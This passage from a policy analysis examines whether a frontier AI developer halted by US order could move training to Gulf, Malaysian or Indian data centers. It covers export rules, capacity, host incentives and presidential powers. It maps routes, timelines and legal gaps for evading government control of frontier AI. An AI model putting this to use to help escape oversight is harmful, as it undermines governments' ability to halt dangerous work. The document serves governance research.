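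In the middle case, a frontier training site would need about 2 GW at the end of 2028, more than any single campus planned in Johor. In the low case it would need 1.1 GW, which Kulai or Sedenak could provide if YTL built far faster than it has so far. By 2029 India would be a more likely location than Johor if Reliance builds even half of Jamnagar. Most plans on this scale will probably be delayed or scaled back, as Oxagon's has been, so Johor, India and the rest of the region may well have no frontier-scale site in 2030.

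The table below covers all data centers in Johor, of which AI chips probably occupy less than half. The figures for 2025 and 2026 combine several consultancies' counts, and the upper limits for later years assume that JLL's total of 7 GW is right.

| Date | Operating | Under construction | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 0.9 GW | 0.3–0.7 GW | 2.1–3.3 GW |
| Start of December 2026 | 1.1–1.3 GW | About 0.6 GW | 2.5–5.3 GW |
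| End of 2027 (projection) | 1.5–1.8 GW | Unknown | Up to 5.5 GW |
| End of 2028 (projection) | 2.0–2.7 GW | Unknown | Up to 5 GW |
| End of 2030 (projection) | 2.5–4 GW | Unknown | Up to 4.5 GW |

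## Who may run advanced American chips in these countries?

As of December 2026, any developer based in the United States can have advanced chips delivered to Malaysia or India without an export license, although suppliers must report shipments to Malaysia. In the UAE, only eight named American companies and their subsidiaries can import them without a license, and Anthropic isn't one of them. In Saudi Arabia, every developer needs a license. The rules on renting chips that are already installed are much looser, except for Chinese companies.

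### How US export rules follow a chip

The EAR apply to a product wherever it goes, so an advanced American chip stays under US rules after it reaches a data center abroad. Depending on the country and the companies involved, three kinds of transaction can require a license from BIS:

- an export, which sends the chip out of the United States
- a reexport, which sends it from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to Malaysia
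- an in-country transfer, which changes who uses the chip, or for what, within one foreign country. A data center in Johor that sells its chips to the company next door is making a transfer.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips, and many of them never enter the United States. The EAR still cover these chips, under a provision for foreign-made products that depend on American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* applied this provision to advanced chips bound for any country. BIS kept that worldwide reach when it rescinded most of the rest of the rule in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer therefore can't avoid the EAR by buying Nvidia chips from a factory in Asia.

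Some license requirements depend on the destination, and others depend on the buyer or the intended use. Chinese companies, for example, need a license for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, even in countries where other buyers don't. This rule dates from November 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it still applies. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies, and companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

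Renting has long been a major exception to US export controls on chips. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that the EAR don't cover computing power provided over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning is that the customer receives only the results, not the chip. Chinese developers could therefore rent chips in Southeast Asia that they would have needed a license to buy.

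Some restrictions still apply to chips after they are installed. BIS can attach conditions to the license under which the chips arrived, including limits on who uses them. The EAR also forbid people to use or service chips that they know reached a country illegally. In its May guidance, BIS told legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had "until further notice."

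### The AI Diffusion Rule would have kept foreign sites small

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for favored countries and approved companies. Large American cloud companies could have applied for a general authorization to build abroad, subject to three limits on where they placed their AI computing power:

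- at least 50% had to stay in the United States
- no more than 25% could be outside the United States and 18 close allies
- no more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group.

Japan and South Korea were among the 18 allies. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India were not, so the 7% limit would have applied to each of them.

The 7% limit would have mattered most to a relocating developer. A company with similar chips at all its sites would have needed about 7 GW in total before it could place 500 MW in Abu Dhabi or Johor. That total is 70% of EPRI's estimate for the whole world in 2025. OpenAI, which had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, could have placed only about 130 MW in any one of these countries.

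The rule would therefore have lengthened the relocation window in the Gulf, Malaysia and India. Several American companies could still have built next to each other, but a developer would have had to rent from all of them to get enough chips for a frontier run. The rule would have done much less to prevent a move to Japan or South Korea, where only the 50% limit applied.

The rule would also have made models harder to move. Its official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose owners keep them private. (Weights are a model's parameters, and whoever has them can run the model.) According to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, data center companies with BIS's approval could have stored these weights only in favored countries, or in facilities elsewhere that a company from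 a favored country owned or operated. A site with only Emirati or Malaysian owners and operators would not have qualified.

None of this took effect in practice. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the rest, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, including its category for model weights, so a developer that moved its weights abroad today would no longer face an export control written specifically for model weights.

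### The UAE: eight American companies and two Emirati ones

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close US allies. Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered access" to chips. Some law firms consider such accounts overstated, and the rule itself is much narrower than that phrase suggests. In Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS kept the license requirement for advanced chips and exempted only the following recipients:

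- agencies of the UAE government, including the armed forces
- G42 and Core42, G42's cloud computing company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The government's exemption doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so hiring a foreign developer as a contractor wouldn't exempt that developer. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, also needs licenses, although BIS intends to review its applications favorably.

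A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. Oracle can therefore bring in chips for OpenAI without a license, but whether it can do the same for Anthropic depends on whether a remote tenant counts as an end user. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the product, which is a poor description of a company that only rents computing time. BIS's old position on renting also suggests that Anthropic wouldn't count. But a supplier that guessed wrong could lose its own access to American chips, so it would probably ask BIS first.

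Anthropic could also apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS must notify the applicant within another five days. If the government had no objection, approval would add at most about five weeks to the relocation window, and probably nothing if the developer was still negotiating for a site. But a developer leaving to escape a US order would be asking the same government for approval.

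The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts before then. BIS wrote that the two companies will need to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, but did not say what that would involve. The deadline matters less for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, which should open around the end of 2026, than for the eight buildings planned after it. If G42 lost its exemption, OpenAI and Oracle could still import chips for those buildings. An unlisted developer that hoped to rent from G42 would have fewer new chips available.

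Being on the list doesn't override the EAR's other restrictions on particular users and uses. If BIS put a developer on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies and other organizations, suppliers would need a license to send that developer chips even if a listed company like Oracle was involved.

### Malaysia and its neighbors since November 2026

Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia didn't in practice need a license for advanced chips. The Diffusion Rule required one, but BIS enforced that requirement only for Chinese companies and for countries on its older restricted lists, which didn't include Malaysia.

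BIS changed this with an interim rule that took effect on November 19. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to buyers who aren't allowed to have the chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. The exemption requires monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, and Morrison Foerster note that whoever ships or transfers the chips must file them. Unlike in the UAE, a US developer doesn't have to be on a list, so Anthropic could buy chips for a rented hall in Johor as easily as OpenAI could.

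This suits campuses like YTL's at Kulai, where most tenants can install their own chips. If YTL bought the chips and rented them out instead, it might need a license, since it is a Malaysian company. It is less clear whether it would need one to buy chips specifically for an American tenant.

A developer would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters abroad as well as its training. A company that reincorporated in Singapore, with no American parent, would need a license for new chips in Malaysia like any other foreign buyer. So it would have to choose between easy access to chips and getting its management out of reach of American courts.

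### New limits on renting to Chinese companies

The November rule also narrows the exception for renting. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies or others on the arms embargo list. BIS reviews applications case by case.

BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. A frontier run needs roughly 800 times as many, so Chinese companies need a license to rent enough chips for even a fairly small training run.

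Suppliers can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that share resources and work over a network as one system. But it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, which could spare some of Johor's social media tenants.

Chips already installed are covered too. If a data center starts providing more than 750 H100s' worth of computing to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license, even if the chips arrived years earlier for another purpose. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that keep serving Chinese customers without one risk losing access to future chips. If Chinese tenants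 leave as a result, some of their space in Johor may become available to others.

The legal basis for parts of this is uncertain. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about earlier data center projects with Chinese tenants contestable. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). If it became law, BIS would have a firmer basis for restricting whole classes of rental.

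Chinese developers can also seek American chips for use at home. Since January, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has decided case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia H200s and weaker chips to China, instead of presuming that it would refuse. But H200s are two generations older than the Rubin chips that Humain and others plan to install.

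### Reactions to the November rule

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Decisions about chips in Malaysia now seem to involve officials well above BIS, the agency that issues the licenses.

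In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes". EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

Malaysia has been more cooperative. On November 24, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia was advising data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist. One of them is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

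Malaysia has good reason to cooperate. BIS wrote that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. The advice to operators concerns companies with suspected links to China, so it's only weak evidence of how Malaysia would treat an American developer. But it suggests that a developer on a US blacklist would have trouble renting in Johor, even if the EAR didn't directly forbid the lease.

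### Saudi Arabia and India

Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The UAE was in the same group until July. The November rule restored the older license requirement for this group, and its exemption for American companies covers only the five newly added countries. Microsoft can send chips to its own data centers in Malaysia without a license but would need one for Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait or Bahrain.

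Saudi Arabia doesn't seem to have a list of exempt companies like the UAE's, so Humain depends on individual approvals, such as the one for 35,000 Blackwell chips in November 2025. Its first planned supercomputer and its October 2026 expansion would together use about 45,000 chips, many of them faster than Blackwell chips. Unless Humain has already received further approvals, it will probably need another to finish even this modest program.

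A new site for a frontier run would need a license for far more chips. At about 3 kW per chip, 500 MW of total power could run roughly 170,000 chips, nearly five times as many as the US approved for Humain in 2025. A developer could apply during construction, so licensing would not necessarily delay the project. But if the US refused, the developer would have no legal way to get advanced Nvidia chips for the site.

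Companies can run advanced chips much more easily in India, which has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018 and has no general license requirement for them. The Diffusion Rule would have changed that, but BIS never enforced it, and the November rule doesn't add India to the countries with a diversion risk. Reliance could therefore fill its planned site at Jamnagar without US licenses as long as the users weren't Chinese. Developers from Europe or elsewhere could also buy chips for use in India without a license, which they can't do in Malaysia.

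### Installed chips and future deliveries

BIS could probably remove a developer from the UAE list, or end its exemption in Malaysia, within days, because it doesn't have to publish a proposal and wait for comments before it changes export rules. The UAE rule took effect the day BIS released it, and the November rule took effect three days after its release.

A developer that lost access to new chips could still finish a 140-day training run at a full-size site it had already rented, as long as the landlord honored the lease and the chips kept working. After that, its chips would fall further behind the frontier each year.

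To cut the developer off sooner under the EAR, BIS would have to restrict rentals of installed chips, as it has just done for Chinese companies. Doing the same to an American company would raise new legal questions, because the November rule depends on where customers are headquartered.

The table shows what each kind of developer may do under the EAR in December 2026. It assumes that the US government hasn't used emergency powers or a blacklist against the developer, and that a data center has enough capacity for the developer. "Chinese" includes companies from Macau and from countries under US arms embargoes. The entries for Malaysia also apply to Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

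| Developer | Chips | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, on the UAE list (such as OpenAI) | Installed | May rent | May rent if the chips' license allows it | May rent | May rent |
| | New | No license needed | License needed | No license needed if the supplier reports | No license needed |
| US, not on the list (such as Anthropic) | Installed | Probably may rent, but unclear | May rent if the chips' license allows it | May rent | May rent |
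| | New | License or place on the list needed | License needed | No license needed if the supplier reports | No license needed |
| Chinese | Installed | License needed above about 750 H100s | License needed above about 750 H100s | License needed above about 750 H100s | License needed above about 750 H100s |
| | New | License needed | License needed | License needed | License needed |
| Other foreign | Installed | Probably may rent, but unclear | May rent if the chips' license allows it | May rent | May rent |
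| | New | License or place on the list needed | License needed | License needed | No license needed |

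## Would the capacity be free, and would the host government allow its use?

At the end of 2026, OpenAI is the only frontier developer known to have a claim to a large AI site in the Gulf or Johor. Any other developer would probably have to persuade tenants to leave Nusajaya, which could take three to nine months. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia might welcome a developer that left the United States on good terms, but they would probably refuse to host it if the US government had ordered it to stop and pressed them to keep it out.

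### Tenants and contracts

American companies have first claim to most of the UAE's AI campus. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis of the May 2025 agreements, cites reports that the United States would let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centers on the campus would get the rest. At 3 kW per chip, each year's purchases would fill about 300 MW of capacity for G42 and about 1.2 GW for the American companies.

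Nobody is building that fast in Abu Dhabi, so for now construction limits capacity more than this quota does. If the same split applied to the first 200 MW, G42 would have about 40 MW, or 8% of what a frontier run needs. But the split may be out of date, because the July 2026 export rule lets G42 and eight American companies import chips without a license and doesn't seem to divide the chips between them.

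It is also unclear who will own the chips. Just Security raises the possibility of G42 owning the whole cluster and giving American companies exclusive rights to rent parts of it. G42 could then take the chips back more easily, but a newcomer could still use them only if the tenants left or G42 broke their contracts.

In Johor, DayOne hasn't said which of its customers use Nusajaya. Humain has little running that anyone could rent.

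Owners in these countries rarely publish lease terms. In the industry generally, large tenants tend to lease space and power for ten years or more, while customers who also rent the chips often sign for two to five years. More than 90% of Johor's capacity opened after 2023, so few ten-year leases there will end before 2034, though chip rentals would end sooner. If every tenant at Nusajaya had a three-year contract and the end dates were evenly spread, about 160 MW would come up for renewal each year.

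Much of this capacity will probably go to inference, although no one has published a figure for the share. The Straits Times reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

Inference tenants are easier to move than training tenants. An order to stop training at home could make them even easier to move, because the developer could use its idle training chips there for the inference it had been doing abroad. OpenAI, for example, could serve its Gulf customers from Texas, with an extra delay of roughly a fifth of a second, and train in Abu Dhabi. Inference for Emirati agencies might have to stay in Abu Dhabi if their data can't leave the country.

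### Four ways to get capacity

**Already being the tenant** is the fastest way to get capacity, because there is no lease to negotiate. Anthropic expected to get Colossus 1 within a month of signing, so two to six weeks seems reasonable for OpenAI, which would have already signed, to move its inference elsewhere and prepare the site for training. It would have at most 200 MW at first, and only if the first two buildings have opened. OpenAI would also need the cooperation of Oracle, which will help operate the site and, like OpenAI, has to obey American orders.

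**Renting empty space.** A developer could move into a vacant hall with working chips in a month or two, but there are hardly any such halls. Johor has about 8 MW vacant, which would hold fewer than 3,000 chips. Moving into a hall without chips takes longer. Humain has allowed eight months to get 50 MW ready for its US customer, and a larger order could easily take a year.

Colossus 1 is the nearest precedent for buying out tenants, but it was unusually easy because a single owner could spare the whole site. At Nusajaya, an AI developer would probably have to negotiate with DayOne and several tenants, who would find almost no other space in Johor.

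Money might not be the main obstacle. In the Carnegie model described earlier, a new 100 MW data center brings in nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, all 473 MW at Nusajaya would cost about $900 million a month, or a little over $4 billion for a 144-day run. Paying the tenants the same amount to leave would bring the total to about $9 billion. The price could be lower because some of Nusajaya's chips are old, or much higher if the tenants knew how badly the developer needed the site.

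One tenant that refused to leave wouldn't necessarily block the move. A developer that cleared half the campus could start a run there and finish it in about ten months. Some tenants may leave anyway because of the new US limits on renting to Chinese companies. The estimate of three to nine months for a buyout is a guess, because there is no public example of a company buying out a whole AI campus with several tenants.

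The Emirati and Saudi governments have enough influence over G42 and Humain to reassign their chips quickly. Moving the existing users and preparing for training might take one to three months. But at the end of 2026, reassigning the chips would free only about 40 MW at G42, on the assumption above, or less than 100 MW at Humain.

A government could also take chips from American tenants. Just Security lists this as one thing Gulf states might do if they decided AI was too important to leave to others. The UAE could get the full 200 MW this way, but it would have to run the site without OpenAI and Oracle and would probably lose its supply of American chips.

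| Way in | Time until training restarts | Most capacity available at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Already the tenant | 2–6 weeks | 200 MW in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, if open |
| Empty space with chips | 1–2 months | A few megawatts in Johor |
| Empty space without chips | 8–12 months | Probably tens of megawatts |
| Buying out tenants | 3–9 months | 473 MW at Nusajaya |
| Capacity from the state | 1–3 months | About 40 MW from G42 or under 100 MW from Humain |

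These times assume that the host government agrees and that the US government doesn't stop the developer in some other way.

### What would a host gain or lose?

A frontier developer would bring the host country prestige, skilled staff and heavy spending. In 2025 an unnamed US official said the G42 deal could put the world's most powerful AI training facility in the UAE by 2029, according to Just Security. The host would also gain influence over the technology. Transformer notes that the country where the chips are has more say over who may use them and over safety rules. A developer with nowhere else to go would have little bargaining power, so the host could ask for shares in the company or early access to its models.

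The host could also use the developer to bargain with Washington. For example, it could let training begin and then offer to stop it in return for more chips or a defense commitment. This gives the host a reason to let the developer in, but it also makes the host an unreliable refuge, since it might gain most by giving the developer up.

The host government's main reason to refuse is its dependence on the United States. It needs American chips to expand, and American suppliers for replacement parts and software updates. A developer could stock enough spares for one run, but the host's other data centers would need support for years. China couldn't easily replace this supply. In May 2025, Malaysia announced the first deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which involved just 3,000 chips, according to Just Security. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have provided 0.5% of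 what a frontier run now needs. Huawei makes more chips today, but Chinese companies want them too.

A host government might also fear what the developer was building. The US government would probably justify an order to stop by calling the work dangerous, and people in Abu Dhabi or Johor would be no safer from a dangerous AI system than people in California. There is little public evidence of how much weight any of the three governments would give this risk.

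All of this depends on how much the White House cares. If an American court ordered a developer to stop but the president disagreed with the ruling, a host government could accept the developer with little fear of losing American chips or protection.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE stands to gain or lose the most. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42 and oversees national security, so the government could decide within days whether to allow use of the capacity.

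The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for access to Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times. The investment gives the UAE assets that US authorities could freeze.

The UAE still needs chips for up to 4.8 GW of its planned campus. If it let a halted developer use the first 200 MW, it would risk the chip supply for 24 times as much capacity. Washington could respond by letting G42's exemption from chip licensing expire in April 2027, which would require no new restriction on the company.

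The war has made the UAE more dependent on the United States for defense and given it more reason to want a well-known tenant. Daniel Benaim, a former US official now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that the conflict was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens.

American pressure has worked before, at least on a developer. In late 2024, Transformer wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly discussed building data centers with the UAE and turned to American sites only when officials in Washington expressed concern. An order to stop, backed by threats against the host, would be much stronger pressure.

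The UAE would probably refuse to host a halted developer in 2026, though there is perhaps a one in ten chance it would accept. That chance could rise by 2028. A country with 1 GW of installed chips could let a developer finish a run even if chip deliveries stopped, although the installed chips would soon be out of date. If Emirati leaders believed that one more run would produce an extremely valuable model, they might care less about losing future deliveries.

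### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has the strongest commercial reason to accept. Humain is short of committed customers, and it can't borrow from the state's infrastructure fund without them. A frontier developer could fill several buildings and make it easier to finance the next ones. The decision would also be simple, since the state controls Humain.

Saudi Arabia has less export status to lose than the UAE because it already needs a license for every purchase of advanced chips. But that also means the US government could easily reject Humain's next application, and Humain depends on future licenses for nearly everything it plans to build.

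Saudi Arabia has other options in principle. Just Security points out that Saudi Arabia and the UAE have deep economic ties with China, and that oil sales to China provide much of the money the Gulf states have promised to invest in the United States. China could offer Saudi Arabia political support and some chips, though probably too few for Humain's plans.

A halted developer might have a slightly better chance in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, perhaps 15%, because Humain needs customers more than G42 does. This hardly matters in 2026, since Saudi Arabia has little capacity to offer. It could matter more around 2030 if Humain has a gigawatt or so and still lacks enough customers to fill it.

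### Malaysia

Private companies own most of the data centers in Johor, Malaysia, so the government has less control over who moves in than Gulf governments do. A developer would probably need approval from senior officials before it got any chips in the Gulf, but in Johor it could sign a lease with a private landlord and might start training before the government decided whether to intervene.

The Malaysian government could still stop the run. It regulates the electricity supply, and the state of Johor approves the water supply. The national government also responds quickly to American pressure on data centers, and within days of the new US chip rule it advised operators to cut links with blacklisted companies.

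Malaysia would gain less than a Gulf state by resisting. The rent for Nusajaya would go to DayOne, a Singaporean company, and the Malaysian government owns no equivalent of G42 that could take a stake in the developer or run its chips. Malaysia has no comparable American military protection to lose, but it could lose trade and chip supplies. American cloud companies have also invested heavily in Johor and could take future projects elsewhere.

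Singapore could also intervene by pressuring DayOne. A halted developer probably has about a one-in-ten chance of staying in Malaysia long enough to finish a training run, though its chance of starting one is higher.

### Could governments agree in advance not to host?

If the home government reached an agreement with host countries before any order to stop, it wouldn't have to negotiate with each one while the developer was moving. The agreement wouldn't need many members at first. Among the countries examined here, only Malaysia appears to have a site near frontier scale at the end of 2026, and the UAE may have the next one. But each host would be tempted to leave if the others stayed in, because it would then be the only one open to the developer and could charge more.

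No such agreement is known to exist. The closest recent document is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine other countries signed on November 15, 2026, as part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. The other signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Malaysia didn't sign.

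Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the declaration is meant to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. Governments could interpret that to cover a developer that moved its models abroad in defiance of an order, but published accounts mention no duty to turn such a developer away. The declaration sets up five working groups, including one on technology security, but does not specify how governments will carry out their commitments. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

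The talks between the United States and China haven't produced a hosting rule either. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne). In a broader account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Neither account mentions data centers in other countries that might host a halted developer.

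Even the military understanding is vague, since neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they ever agreed on a hosting rule, it would mainly affect chips, because a host that lost its American supply could no longer hope to replace it with Huawei chips.

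Britain wants a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
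- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would require a country to turn away a developer that another government had stopped. Britain could still add such a clause, because governments haven't negotiated the text yet. But of the three main hosts, only Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20, so the UAE and Malaysia would have to join the compact separately.

The United States could get a narrower promise sooner by making it a condition of access to chips. The UAE has already accepted limits on its dealings with China to get chips. BIS could ask for a promise not to host halted developers when it considers extending G42's exemption and when Humain next applies for a license. Malaysia would be harder to bind this way, because most of the chips at Nusajaya probably arrived without a license that BIS could have attached conditions to.

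## Could the US government stop a developer from moving?

The government could probably stop a US developer from moving its training abroad if the president wanted it to. It can restrict a company's models within hours and block payments and chip purchases soon afterward. Stopping a developer that already rented a large site from a foreign company would be harder, because no chips would have to leave the US and some of the government's other tools work slowly.

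### The argument that developers can't leave

Redwood Research argued in February 2026 that frontier AI companies probably can't leave the United States. It has in mind a company that wants to escape the US government's control completely, and so has to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. The argument has four premises:

1. The president can block the move without asking Congress, using the EAR to stop exports of chips and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop transactions with foreigners.
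2. A company can't leave in secret.
3. A company that leaves its US assets behind loses its competitive position, unless it is already extremely far ahead.
4. Officials, Congress and the public would support stopping it.

If these are right, a threat to leave gives a company no leverage against regulation.

The argument applies to companies that want to stay at the frontier, which is harder than restarting training. A developer could still finish one more frontier run even if it lost its bank accounts, its investors and eventually its place among the leaders. That run would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to halt dangerous work.

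### How the president's powers work

Under the EAR, moving chips to another country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same. If a developer tried to ship the roughly 170,000 chips that a 500 MW site can hold, BIS could require a license and deny it.

BIS can do this without rewriting its rules by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that particular exports now need a license. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a letter takes effect immediately, with no public comment period. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

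IEEPA, a 1977 law, lets the president restrict financial transactions and contracts after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. The president can then block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, as long as the people or property involved are under US jurisdiction. *Presidential authorities*, in the U.S. Code, also lets the president block a transaction while officials are still investigating it. The president must consult Congress where possible and report to it immediately, but doesn't need its permission.

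A lease with DayOne or G42 would qualify because the landlord is foreign, and so would a bank transfer to pay the rent. The civil fine for breaking an order can reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Renting all of Nusajaya would cost about $900 million a month by the earlier estimate, so each monthly payment could bring a fine of about $1.8 billion. People who deliberately break an order can also go to prison.

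IEEPA doesn't cover everything a departing company would take. It exempts ordinary travel, so the president couldn't use it to keep researchers from flying to Abu Dhabi. It also exempts "information or informational materials" in any format. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that an AI model is arguably informational material. If courts agreed, the president couldn't use IEEPA to stop a company from sending its weights abroad, as Redwood Research assumes. The EAR are better suited to controlling weights because they cover technology as well as physical goods.

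A developer could also argue that the threat isn't foreign, since the company is American and did its work in California. Redwood Research expects a broad reading of the law to cover frontier AI that leaves US control. That seems likely, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in February 2026 by ruling that the law doesn't allow tariffs, but that decision would give a departing developer little help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the Court contrasted tariffs with the law's other powers, which it linked to "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. A developer could try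 the same argument, but IEEPA explicitly allows the president to block transactions, whereas it never mentions tariffs.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials believed that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in software.

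In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and disagreed with the order, but said it would comply. It couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The whole process took about a day. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico account of 24 hours of tense calls between the company and senior officials before the order. The government then gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and both models were off by midnight. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS later told Congress other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

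By comparison, even a developer that already had a site abroad would need an estimated two to six weeks to restart training there. So the government could act long before the developer was ready, if it knew about the move.

The government also got its way with an order that might not have survived in court. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The Commerce Department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict foreigners everywhere. A customer's lawsuit never tested the order, because the customer dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the models returned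 on July 1 (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

This is good evidence that the government can control a company that stays. Anthropic wanted to keep doing business in the United States, hoped to get its models back, and could carry out the order by itself. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that frontier models typically run on servers in the United States and that their weights never leave the country.

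The episode is much weaker evidence about a company that leaves. The order restricted access to finished models and didn't require Anthropic to stop training. A developer that had already moved would have less to lose by disobeying, and US officials themselves couldn't switch off its chips.

### A developer that already rents a gigawatt abroad

Redwood Research assumes that most of the computing power frontier developers use is in the United States, though it says it did not find good estimates for every company. The assumption is reasonable for 2026, since the five largest known AI sites are all American. It could be less true of some developers by 2028.

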